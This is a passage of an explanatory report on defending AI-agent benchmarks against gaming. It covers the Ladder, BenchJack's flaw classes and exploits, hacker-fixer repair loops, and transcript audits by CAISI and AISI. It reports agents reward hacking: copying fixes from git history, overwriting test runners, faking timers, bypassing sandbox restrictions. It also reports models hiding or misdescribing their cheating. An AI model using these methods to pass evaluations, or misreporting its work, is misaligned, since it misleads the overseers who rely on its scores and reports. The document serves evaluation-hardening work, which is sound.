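The trick that defeats rounding doesn't work well here. An agent can find the edge only by crossing it, which raises the record and puts the next edge at least half a point higher. Submitting random answer sheets also works poorly. Of 400 random sheets, about 200 score above 50%, but on average only six or seven score higher than every sheet before them, and the agent learns little from the rest.

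Blum and Hardt tested a version of the Ladder that sets the margin with a statistical test of whether the new submission is really better. On a simulated leaderboard with 4,000 labels, the random-sheet attack badly inflated scores under the scoring system of Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions. Under the Ladder, scores were inflated no more than expected from picking the best of many random sheets. The Ladder also ranked 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition almost exactly as Kaggle had, so it did little harm to honest competitors.

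The theoretical guarantee is less useful for small tests. The Ladder's worst-case error grows with the cube root of log(kn)/n, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items. This barely changes as k increases, whereas Kaggle's error grows with the square root of k. But for 1,000 submissions on 1,000 items, it is about 24 percentage points, before any constant factor. For a test that small, the experiments support using the Ladder more strongly than the proof does.

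The Ladder is weaker when several agents work together. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Nine agents that share a forum are in effect one participant with nine accounts, so they should share a single record.

Reporting several scores also weakens the Ladder. With one overall score, the agent learns something only when it sets a new record. If the scorer reports chat, maths and code separately, a submission can set a record by being the best under some weighting of the three, so many more submissions count as records. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove that with a fixed number of criteria, the required test size grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. But when the number of criteria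 itself grows with that logarithm, the required size grows with the square root of the number of submissions, which removes the Ladder's advantage.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each, making up to 32,768 submissions. In one setup, the scorer revealed a submission's result on each criterion unless an earlier submission had beaten it on all of them. In 95% of trials, the attacker ranked first on the reused test but not on fresh questions. When the scorer revealed only new overall records, this happened in 49% of trials, so announcing only records isn't enough against a determined attacker with thousands of attempts. They leave open how often ordinary development causes the problem.

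### Testing on new datasets

These defences all target luck and leaked labels. They don't stop an agent that always picks the most common maths answer. Its predictions are accurate on this test and on any other test built the same way, so the Ladder would correctly report its score as a new best.

Wen and colleagues, who believe evaluation design is becoming the bottleneck in this kind of research, recommend testing the agents' methods on entirely new datasets. Burns and colleagues took a similar precaution in 2023. They evaluated their methods against the correct labels many times during development, but held out their largest model and about half of their language tasks.

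For the transfer test, the researchers applied two of the agents' methods from the chat task to maths and code, tuning settings but leaving the methods unchanged. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, where the human baseline was about half as high. The second reached 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on what the student could predict without training, and the student was much weaker at judging code. Tuning on the new tasks may have raised these figures, but a method that only exploited quirks of the chat data is unlikely to have recovered most of the gap on maths.

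The researchers tried one method at production scale on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems and data on which replies people find helpful. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' "most effective method", but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task, well below the best method's 0.97, so the trial doesn't show whether the best method would have worked. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of getting judgements out of the larger model was too simple. They also accept that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them.

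The experiment already had a safeguard against this, but it didn't catch the agents' shortcuts on maths and code. Each task had an out-of-distribution test, made of data that differs from the training data. The maths questions came from a different source, the AIME competition, and the code problems were harder ones from the same collection. Researchers commonly use such tests to catch a model that has learned a superficial pattern, on the assumption that the pattern will fail on unfamiliar data.

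The shortcuts probably kept working because the new questions preserved the patterns behind them. If language models tend to agree on the right answer to one set of maths problems, they will often agree on the right answer to another. If one model writes better programs than the rest, it probably also does so on harder problems. An out-of-distribution test can detect a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there, so the designer has to vary the clue that the shortcut uses. For these tasks, that could mean showing one candidate answer per maths problem, or including equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs from each model.

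*GroundEval* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents can find evidence in records, applies several controls of this kind while generating its questions. It limits how many questions involve the same person or type of event, balances the categories of answer, and shuffles the order. The language model that words the questions never receives the correct answer, so it can't hint at the answer. These controls work only for clues the designer thought of. Wen and colleagues, for example, had balanced their programs by difficulty but not by author.

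Bertran and colleagues tested a check that doesn't require guessing the clue. They compressed the agent's method into a description of at most 128 tokens and gave it to a fresh agent, which had the training data but not the validation data or its scores. If the fresh agent couldn't match the original result, they flagged the original. This caught all 38 overfitted models and wrongly flagged six of the other 64. It works because such a short description can't hold hundreds of memorised labels. But a dataset shortcut such as "choose the most common answer" fits easily into 128 tokens, so it would pass the check.

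A new dataset also stops being an independent test once somebody uses it to make a choice. Chen and colleagues kept a benchmark hidden from their agents, then used it to pick which of the leading methods to examine further. They therefore treated it as a validation set for that choice and used a separate audit as the final test. An AI model invented new scenarios for the audit, which had played no part in the selection.

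## Attacking the evaluation before release

Outsiders found many of the flaws described so far only after companies had published scores on the benchmarks. A designer can find many of them by attacking the evaluation before releasing it. But Bercovich warns in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) that a growing market for evaluation environments pushes people to release tasks quickly, often before anyone has seriously tried to break the grader.

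It makes sense to start with the easiest attacks. The designer runs an agent that does nothing, then one that gives trivial answers, then goes through a checklist. After that, a capable attacker tries to get a high score without solving the tasks. The designer fixes whatever the attacker exploited and has it try again.

### Agents that do nothing

On the bill-splitting task, a do-nothing agent submits the library unchanged. The 100-cent test fails, but the 90-cent test passes because 90 divides evenly by three. The grader requires both tests to pass, so the agent scores 0. If the grader gave half a point per test, the agent would score 50%.

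Zhu and colleagues report that the do-nothing agent that scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks also scored 6% on its retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a later check, made without calling a language model, in which an empty run passed five of the 115 retail tasks, or about 4%. Princeton's page on the airline tasks, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, now warns that 24 of the 50 have known faults in their grading or instructions, and points readers to a version without them.

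An empty submission can also expose plain programming errors. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to summarise a chapter but stopped after reading the file. The harness marked the empty submission invalid but still gave it a perfect score.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) presents a test in which an agent migrates database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. One metric compared the behaviour of the old and new code and treated two empty outputs as identical. Oracle produced no output on 11 of the first 20 pieces of code, so an agent could do well by submitting nothing. An empty migration beat the real agent on every headline metric published up to that point.

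*Beyond Leaderboards* therefore rejects any headline metric on which a do-nothing agent scores at least as well as a reference agent. This is a low bar, since a metric would pass if the do-nothing agent scored 38% and the reference agent scored 39%. The checklist in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* is stricter and treats any task that gives points for an empty response as flawed. This is more useful to a designer because it identifies the tasks to repair.

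### Agents that give trivial answers

An agent that always answers but never does the work tests other parts of the grader. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that printed τ-bench's entire database scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks. It passed about one more airline task and four more retail tasks than the do-nothing agent, so most of its passes came from tasks that rewarded inaction.

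*BIABench* (2026), which tests the analysis of biological images, ran a good set of fixed submissions through its grader. Each task's true answers scored about 1.0 wherever the task had an answer file. An empty folder scored zero for results on every task, as did a report that described a complete analysis but came with no output files. The AI judge found no evidence in that report for any item on the marking scheme. The report is the most important of the three submissions when a judge reads the agent's own account of its work.

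If an agent can guess, the designer should also measure how well guessing scores. *CogArena* (2026) gives agents interactive psychology experiments, and its designers wrote a script that presses a random valid key on every trial. The script passed some checks too easily, so they tightened two, dropped one and replaced another. The script still scores above zero because over 100 sessions a few statistical tests come out positive by chance. Publishing the script's score lets readers see how far an agent's score exceeds chance.

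### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Simple agents can't find a flaw that takes any skill to exploit. Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in 2025 to make the search for flaws more systematic. They drew on their experience and on 17 agent benchmarks, most of which leading AI companies had used to report results.

The checklist distinguishes two conditions for a meaningful score. *Task validity* means that an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability the designer wants to measure. *Outcome validity* means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent succeeded.

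On the bill-splitting task, the copied fix reveals a failure of task validity, and the special case for 100 cents reveals one of outcome validity. Both conditions also cover errors that hurt honest agents, such as an impossible task (task validity) or a test that rejects a correct fix (outcome validity).

The boundary between task validity and outcome validity isn't always clear. Zhu and colleagues first present τ-bench's reward for doing nothing as a failure of task validity and later list it under checks for outcome validity, but the fix is the same either way.

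The checklist has 10 items on task validity, 20 on outcome validity and 13 on reporting. Several concern ordinary reliability, such as clearing leftover files between tasks and stopping a run when an outside service fails. Another is to look for odd patterns in trial runs. For example, if agents succeed only on the difficult tasks, those tasks may contain a shortcut. The reporting items include estimating how much known flaws affect the scores and publishing the score of a trivial agent.

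Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The resulting errors were smallest on WebArena, which overestimated performance by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points, and largest on SWE-Lancer, where the error could reach 100 points.

These figures measure different things. A deliberately dishonest agent could gain 100 points on SWE-Lancer, but that is weak evidence about the scores companies had already published. The 31-point error on KernelBench comes from rechecking programs that an AI system had actually written.

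A checklist also depends on the person using it to notice the problem. The assessment of KernelBench, which rewards fast programs, recorded no vulnerabilities in the benchmark's implementation, although another item noted that the agent's program ran in the same process as the reference solution. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* that an agent could replace the function that reads the clock with one that always returns zero, and the benchmark would report an infinite speedup. Someone trying to cheat is more likely to think of this than someone completing a checklist.

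### BenchJack's eight kinds of flaw

In May 2026, Hao Wang and five colleagues at UC Berkeley presented BenchJack, an automated attacker for agent benchmarks, in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* They began by reviewing known cases of reward hacking and sorting the causes into eight classes:

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent can change the environment in which grading takes place | On SkillsBench, the agent can replace the program that runs the tests |
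| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers | NetArena's public code includes 5,000 questions with their answers |
| Running the agent's text as code | The grader executes something the agent wrote | AgentBench's database tasks can execute the agent's final answer |
| Unprotected AI judge | The judge may follow instructions hidden in an answer | WebArena inserts the answer directly into the judge's prompt |
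| Weak text matching | The grader accepts answers that merely contain the right words | On WebArena, one long list of numbers matches many different answers |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | Some route to a pass skips the real check | OSWorld gives credit on 30 tasks to any agent whose last action is to declare failure |
| Trusting the agent's output | The grader accepts results that the agent could have written | FrontierSWE reads the score from a file that the agent can write in advance |
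| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task doesn't require | AgentBench's database container can control other containers on the host computer |

The classes overlap, so counts by class are approximate. For example, the paper lists SWE-bench's trust in the agent's files as poor isolation in one place and as trusting the agent's output in another.

The Berkeley team also turned the classes into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions. The first 28 cover isolation, the handling of the agent's input, AI judges, text matching and score calculation, scoring logic, and permissions. One question is whether the grader drops crashed tasks from the total, and another is whether it calls the checking functions it imports. The last two questions are about testing the evaluation by attacking it. A reviewer should ask "what if the agent controlled this?" about each input the grader reads.

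The Berkeley checklist is better at finding security holes than the one by Zhu and colleagues, but it has little on graders that reject correct work. A designer who used only this checklist could release an evaluation that prevents cheating but that honest agents can't pass.

### How BenchJack attacks a benchmark

BenchJack directs a coding agent, Claude Code in the main experiments, through three stages.

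First, the agent maps the evaluation. It finds the program that starts a run, the scoring code, the task files and any AI judges, and traces where the agent's work enters the grader. It also lists every task so it can later record which ones each flaw affects.

Next, the agent scans for the eight classes of flaw. Conventional code-analysis tools help with simple patterns, such as a function that runs text as code. They are less useful for logic errors, so the agent also reads the scoring code. It records each finding's location, severity and affected tasks.

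Finally, the agent builds a working exploit and runs it, then checks and revises it to pass as many tasks as possible without solving any. This target is sensible because anyone can verify a score, whereas a list of suspected flaws may contain false alarms.

An attacker could always get a perfect score by rewriting the grader before the run, so BenchJack has rules to keep the attack close to a real evaluation. The exploit has to start the benchmark through its official entry point and use the standard agent harness, or a minimal one if no standard exists. It can't modify the benchmark beforehand or rely on the evaluator to misconfigure it. It may use only the information and actions available to a model during a run. A script that gives prepared replies can stand in for the language model, so the result doesn't depend on whether a particular model would cheat.

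Some of the exploits seem to bend these rules, although the flaws they exposed are real. On WebArena, the script that stood in for the agent's model also answered the calls meant for the AI judge and marked the agent's answers correct. A real agent doesn't control the judge's replies, so it might not achieve the same score. On MLE-bench, the exploit downloaded public data, although BenchJack's instructions prohibit the agent from downloading files to cheat.

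### Why the most common flaws did the least damage

BenchJack found 219 flaws in total and working exploits for all ten benchmarks. On nine benchmarks, it passed about 90% or more of the tasks without solving any. On the tenth, AgentBench, it passed all 300 database tasks but none of the other 603.

Some of these attacks had little to do with the task. MLE-bench, for example, creates its hidden test sets by splitting public Kaggle data with a fixed random seed. BenchJack downloaded the original data, repeated the split and recovered the hidden labels for 74 of 75 competitions without training a model.

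Most of the 219 flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Common flaws included running the agent's text as code and gaps in the scoring logic, but an attacker often had to work out a separate exploit for each task. Poor isolation was less common but much more damaging, because one exploit could work on every task.

Terminal-Bench had a flaw that affected one task and another that affected every task. The grader for its countdown-game task executed text from the agent, which could make that task exploitable. The agent and the tests also shared an environment on every task, and BenchJack used this to pass all of them with the same trick. Fixing only the countdown grader would hardly change the score an attacker could get, so a designer should start with the flaws that affect the most tasks.

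### Repairing the benchmarks and attacking again

The Berkeley team then had a coding agent repair each benchmark. The repairs stopped almost all of the original exploits. When BenchJack attacked the repaired versions, however, it often found another way in:

| Benchmark | Tasks exploited at first | Tasks exploited after one repair |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% |
| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% |
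| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% |
| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23% |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% |
| WebArena | 100% | 6% |

Many of the failed repairs blocked a particular trick without fixing its cause. On SWE-bench Verified, the repair rejected submissions containing the configuration files that the first exploit had used, so BenchJack put similar code in an ordinary file that the project loads automatically. On SkillsBench, the repair deleted suspicious programs below a certain size, so BenchJack padded its programs with comments to exceed that size.

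The Terminal-Bench repair was more sophisticated. It surrounded the real test output with secret random markers so that the grader would ignore fake results printed anywhere else. But the agent still had full control of the machine where the tests ran, so BenchJack could replace the program that launched the tests, and the fake results appeared between the genuine markers.

The team continued with AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro, the four benchmarks where the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half. After three rounds of attack and repair, BenchJack could exploit under 10% of the tasks on each, and none on WebArena or OSWorld. The paper's summary says the exploitable share began near 100% on all four, but on AgentBench it began at 33%.

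The paper concludes that the best predictor of a lasting repair is whether the agent is kept away from the process that produces the grader's evidence. If the agent can alter that process, it can also alter any repair made inside the shared environment. Fixed scoring rules, structured results, and graders that reject a run when an expected result is missing also helped. Replacing code execution with a short list of permitted operations worked well too.

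This explanation fits most of the results, but the team arrived at it after seeing them, and MLE-bench is an exception. Its repair removed the private answers from the agent's machine, moved grading to after the run and made the split unpredictable. This isolation protected the grader, but the public test files still had Kaggle's original row numbers, so BenchJack again recovered the labels by matching the rows to the published data.

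SWE-bench Pro suggests that good initial design may not be the whole explanation. In the original version, the program that read the test results ran in the same container as the agent's code. The repair moved that program to the host computer, cut off the network and made the agent's workspace read-only. This partial redesign suggests that a benchmark that poorly separates scoring from the agent's code can be fixed if its maintainers are willing to rebuild that part.

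### Checking that honest solutions still pass

A grader can prevent every exploit by rejecting everything. BenchJack's repair loop had an attacker and a defender, but no third agent to check that honest work still passed. Some of its repairs to OSWorld probably rejected honest work. One gave an automatic zero on tasks where the expected answer came from the agent's own machine. Another required an agent to take at least three actions before declaring a task impossible, so an agent that recognised the problem immediately would fail. The zero exploit rate on OSWorld is less impressive if some of its tasks no longer accept a correct solution.

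Zhong and colleagues added this check in June 2026. In their loop, a "hacker" tries to pass without doing the task, a "fixer" repairs the grader, and a "solver" attempts the task honestly. The loop keeps a repair only if the solver still passes. On KernelBench, they saved time by using the reference solution as the solver. The fixer then blocked a legitimate way of loading code, and the check missed the mistake because the reference didn't load code that way. Running several different honest solutions would make such mistakes easier to catch.

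The loop repeats because one task can have several unrelated flaws. For example, one task asked agents to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed it by installing fake packages, starting a fake process, or replacing the command that reports the resolutions with a script that printed the expected text. Checking that the command is genuine would stop only the last method.

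Letting the attacker read the grader's code also helps, even if agents won't see it in the real evaluation. KernelBench calculates speedup by dividing the reference program's running time by that of the agent's program. One attacker that could read this code slowed down the reference program and got a reported speedup of 93,862 times. None of 49 attackers that couldn't read the code found the trick on that task.

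Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, put the lesson about isolation first. They moved each grader to a separate environment and only then started the loop. Each repair had to pass a review, accept known honest solutions, and let a new solver complete the task without hints. A weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, did the attacking and repairing on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. Stronger models then tested the result. For Claude Opus 5, the share of successful attempts was:

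| Type of attempt | Original | Grader separated | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attack without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack using published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack with access to the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Separation stopped most of the published exploits, but it did almost nothing against an attacker that could read the grader. Such an attacker can find weak tests and write a false solution that passes them, without touching the grading environment. The loop helped with these tests, but nearly two thirds of the attacks still worked.

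Zeng and colleagues also tried collecting up to 15 successful attacks per task and repairing everything at once. Without the checks on honest solutions, this lowered the success rate of the best-informed attacks to 72.5%, but honest success fell to 83.0%. With the checks, the attacks succeeded 83.3% of the time and honest success was 93.8%. Repeated attack and repair reduced the attacks' success rate more than either version did, but honest agents succeeded slightly less often.

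This method works only on tasks that the solver can complete. Both teams excluded tasks that their solver failed at the start. The hardest tasks, which best separate the strongest models, may therefore get the least protection. For these tasks, a designer needs human solutions or a stronger solver.

### What successful and failed attacks prove

A working exploit proves that a flaw exists, but only transcripts of ordinary runs can show whether agents find or use it. BenchJack could study the entire evaluation before attacking it, and its developers accept that a model might struggle to construct some of its exploits during a real run.

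BenchJack had much more access than the models in the audit by Zhong and colleagues, and it could exploit every Terminal-Bench task it tried. The frontier models in the audit, which were instructed to cheat but had no access to the graders, exploited 323 of 1,968 tasks across five benchmarks, or 16%. Designers can use the BenchJack result to see how much there is to repair, while the audit's 16% is closer to what an agent might manage in an evaluation.

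A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because another attacker, or the same one trying again, may succeed. *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a dataset, collected 3,632 exploits from more than 40,000 attempts on 1,860 tasks. That is about 21 attempts per task and one success in every 11 attempts, so a designer who attacks each task only once will probably miss many flaws.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 was reviewed more thoroughly than most benchmarks before release. According to *every benchmark is broken*, a post on LessWrong, its developers spent an average of three hours of human review on each task and had an adversarial agent try to cheat on all of them. Zhong and colleagues still found 13 of its 89 tasks exploitable, and Zeng and colleagues found 47. Both papers report 3,632 successful attacks in total, so the difference may come from how they counted tasks that appear in more than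 one benchmark.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) notes that the next version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, revised 28 tasks after a community review. The maintainers of the official Terminal-Bench repository have also adopted an earlier version of the hacker-fixer loop, so they can repeat the attack when they change a task or a stronger model comes out.

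## Checking finished runs and reporting the score

A designer who has attacked and repaired an evaluation still can't know what the next model will do in it. So once the runs finish, the evaluator has to check which passes the agents earned, decide how to count the others, and publish a score that readers can interpret.

Comparing average scores can reveal a problem but can't show which runs caused it. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) cites CTFusion, a project that tests agents on live hacking competitions. Agents solved 14.4% of an older, reused set of challenges but only 6.3% of the live ones. Giving an agent web search raised its score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of its flags came from public solutions. The live challenges may have been harder, and some of the gain from web search may be legitimate, so somebody has to read the transcripts to separate earned passes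 from gamed ones.

### How CAISI searched its transcripts

CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, and spot checks could easily have missed successful gaming because it is rare. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which AI models read the transcripts first. For each run, a reviewer model receives the transcript, a rubric written for that benchmark, the grader's verdict and the intended solution.

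The rubric lists the known ways to game the benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to leave alone. On the bill-splitting task, one category might cover reading the finished fix, with opening a later release of the library as an example to flag and looking up how Python divides integers as an example to leave alone. CAISI's rubrics also have an "other" category for unlisted tricks and a separate mark for gaming that directly produced a pass.

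CAISI added the verdict and the intended solution because early reviewers made mistakes without them. The reviewers struggled to tell from the transcript whether the agent had passed. On Cybench, they marked legitimate solutions as suspicious, because the challenges hide flags in many different ways and an agent that follows the intended route can look as if it has stumbled on a leak.

For each category that applies, the reviewer gives a confidence from 1 to 10, a reason, and the numbers of the relevant messages. Three models review every transcript, and CAISI reports a detection if their average confidence is at least 5, so scores of 8, 6 and 2 would count. A person then reads the cited messages. CAISI published a case of successful gaming only after a person had confirmed it.

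CAISI deliberately had the first reviewers flag too much, such as every internet search or every passing solution that differed from the expected one. People then checked the flags and turned the false alarms into new examples for the rubric. Cases where the three reviewers disagreed were especially useful because they often exposed an unclear rule. CAISI also kept the human labels to test later versions of the system against them.

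AI reviewers also make mistakes. A reviewer may start solving the task instead of judging the transcript, or may report something that isn't there, according to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers from AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations. Requiring the reviewer to cite the relevant lines reduces false reports. Reviewers can also miss things. Kouremetis found that one overlooked signs of gaming in transcripts of more than 100 messages, such as a search for flag files at step 200, and added a simple pattern search to catch them. But pattern searches can't replace the reviewer. When Dubois and colleagues searched for refusals using words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", they missed clear refusals worded differently.

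Evaluators differ on whether a reviewer should know the score. CAISI supplies it, but Jain hid it from the auditor that read Cursor's SWE-Bench Pro runs, presumably so that a pass wouldn't make the auditor more suspicious. A reviewer doesn't need the score to decide whether an agent opened the accepted fix, but does need it to decide whether a trick produced a pass. An evaluator can ask the first question, record the answer, and then reveal the score before asking the second.

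### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 finished runs, of which agents gamed 1%. An AI reviewer catches 90% of the gamed runs and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean runs | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All runs | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 288 flags (31%) are correct. The reviewer is fairly accurate, but there are 99 clean runs for every gamed one, so a small error rate on the clean runs produces most of the flags. If the evaluator published the share of flagged runs as the gaming rate, it would be 2.9%, almost three times the true rate of 1%. People therefore have to check the flags, but reading 288 transcripts is much more practical than reading 10,000.

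The share of flags that are correct also varies between models. If another model gamed 10% of its runs, the same reviewer would produce 1,080 flags, 83% of them correct. That model would game ten times as often as the first but get less than four times as many flags, so comparing models by the number of unchecked flags understates how much they differ.

Requiring two reviewers to agree would help a lot if they made their mistakes independently. In the first example, both would flag 81 of the gamed runs and only about four of the clean ones, so 95% of the runs they both flagged would be gamed, but the evaluator would miss 19 gamed runs instead of 10. The improvement is probably smaller in practice, because two AI models may misread the same ambiguous action in the same way. Dubois and colleagues also warn that AI graders sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models.

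Missed cases are harder to deal with than false alarms. Dubois and colleagues recommend that people also read some of the unflagged runs. But if the evaluator picks 300 of the 9,712 unflagged runs at random, there is a 73% chance that the sample includes none of the ten missed cases. Finding none shows, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged runs are gamed, which could still be nearly 100 runs.

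Reading runs where gaming is more likely is more efficient. A broad search might select every run that used the internet, and people could then label those runs to find gaming the reviewer had missed. Dubois and colleagues also suggest looking at passes that took suspiciously few steps, and at agents that solved hard tasks while failing easier ones. These samples will mostly miss gaming that leaves none of those signs, so they can't give a complete error rate.

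### AISI's study of five models

In July 2026, AISI published the results of a similar review of its cybersecurity evaluations, in which agents attack a simulated system to find a hidden flag. An AI monitor read each agent's reasoning and actions and labelled both whole runs and individual actions. There were 475 runs for each of five models, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The Decoder gives the rates from AISI's charts, and the counts below follow from them:

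| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 7.8% |

With 475 runs, chance alone could shift each rate by two or three percentage points, and by more if runs on the same task tend to have the same outcome. The order of the three GPT models therefore means little, though the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview is probably real.

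Agents searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target, and probed the evaluation software for answers. The GPT models mostly attacked other systems and searched the web, while the Claude models more often bypassed their sandbox restrictions. Some runs combined several methods. The most serious case occurred on the task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, when the agent's attempt to reach AISI's infrastructure set off a security alert. Such an alert can reach the evaluator during a run, whereas a transcript review may come days later.

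AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. AISI estimated how many it missed by running it on examples of cheating that people had already found, but this test can't cover methods that people have overlooked. The rates are lower bounds only if false alarms are rare, and AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce them. Before publishing a capability score, AISI has people review the transcripts to make sure cheating hasn't inflated it.

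AISI also asked each model after a run whether it had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models did not consistently mention their cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some described a prohibited action as allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes have been a genuine misunderstanding. Reviewers can still use an admission to find where to look in the transcript, but they also need to read the transcript when a model denies cheating.

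The models' visible reasoning was also unreliable evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 varies how much reasoning it writes from action to action, and it wrote none in 87% of its cheating cases. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the prohibited action in 40% of cases. (AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this comparison because it didn't have full access to their reasoning.) Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol questioned whether using a particular control interface would break the rules, then took a different prohibited action, so a reviewer who read only the reasoning might have thought it had avoided cheating.

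A later AISI review shows why a report has to specify whether it is counting actions, runs or separate incidents. AISI found 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs, a per-run rate of 8.2%. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and most of the 19 came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. Reporting "19 violations in 122 runs" would be accurate but would suggest far more separate incidents than there were.

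### A sudden jump as a warning

An unusual score can be a sign of cheating. The evaluation team at Poolside found that the SWE-Bench Pro score of a Laguna M.1 training run had jumped by 20% over a weekend. The new score of about 64% would have put the model at the top of the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. A real improvement in programming should also have raised its scores on other benchmarks, but those had not jumped. The team suspected reward hacking and soon found that the agent was copying fixes from the git history.

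After Poolside removed the later history, its team kept reading samples of the runs. They found agents fetching the original project from GitHub and, when the team blocked GitHub, looking for the fix in package registries and web archives. The jump in scores had led the team only to the leak through the later history.

Some of what Poolside found was hard to classify. On a Terminal-Bench task about simulating light, an agent found a small published program that solved a similar problem and used it as inspiration. The team did not dismiss this as cheating, because relating a new problem to a solved one is an important part of software engineering. An automatic rule against reading other people's code would have failed that run.

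A jump in scores isn't proof of gaming, since a better training method can also cause one. The absence of a jump is only weak evidence against gaming, because scores may rise quite smoothly if a model has gamed the benchmark since its first test.

Another approach compares what agents did instead of what they scored. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that maps behaviour from many transcripts and highlights clusters that are much more common in one model than in others. When the researchers applied it to MiniMax-M2.5, it highlighted a cluster of suspicious git operations that turned out to bypass the task entirely. The model's score dropped significantly after they fixed the leak that allowed this.

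Comparing models has an advantage over using a rubric, because nobody has to describe the trick in advance. Poolside found that its rubric-based AI judges were good at detecting known kinds of gaming but could not be relied on to discover new ones. But a trick that every model uses equally often won't stand out in the comparison, so evaluators still need to read some transcripts closely.

### Three audits of Cybench

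Three audits of Cybench found gaming rates of 0.3% (CAISI), 3.4% (the Meerkat study) and 37.1% (the Dreadnode study, under the prompt with no rule against cheating). The Meerkat study, published by Stein, Brown and colleagues in April 2026, audited several agent benchmarks. According to Kouremetis, it found that agents had gamed 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs by searching for public write-ups or overwriting tests, and that four models were responsible.

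Much of the disagreement comes from what each audit counted:

| Audit | Runs counted as gamed | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Passes confirmed as the result of gaming | All runs | 0.3% |
| Meerkat | Passes obtained through write-ups or overwritten tests | Passes | 3.4% |
| Dreadnode | Passes with any attempt at gaming | Passes | 37.1% |

Kouremetis describes the two earlier results as cheating in "0.3–3.4% of traces", but only CAISI's figure is a share of all runs. Dreadnode's 78 gamed passes are 15.4% of its 506 runs. That share is the fairer comparison with CAISI's figure, and it is still about fifty times higher.

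Different definitions explain some of the remaining difference. CAISI counted a run only if the agent passed because of gaming, whereas Dreadnode counted any search for the solution, successful or not. Dreadnode also gave its agents a dedicated web-search tool, which they used in almost every attempt, while CAISI's agents had to reach the web through the command line or Python.

The two audits also covered different models. CAISI's transcripts came mostly from models released in 2024 and 2025, while nearly all of Dreadnode's models were newer. Only DeepSeek-R1-0528 appears in both audits, and neither found that it had gamed a challenge. This is consistent with the choice of models making a difference, but the evidence is weak because DeepSeek-R1-0528 passed nothing in Dreadnode's baseline runs.

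Kouremetis also suggests that other evaluations may have suppressed cheating with their default prompts. Prompts can have a large effect. Under Dreadnode's most severe prompt, the same audit method found gaming in only 5.9% of passes, not far from Meerkat's figure. But CAISI's prompt can't explain its low rate, because its Cybench prompt had no rule against looking up flags or walkthroughs at the time.

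A figure for how often agents cheat is meaningless without the benchmark and the method used to measure it. CAISI used the same review system throughout, but its results varied widely between benchmarks. Hamin and Edelman report that agents passed by gaming the task in 0.3% of Cybench runs and 4.8% of runs on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, where some tasks had loopholes that several models found.

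### How to count a gamed run

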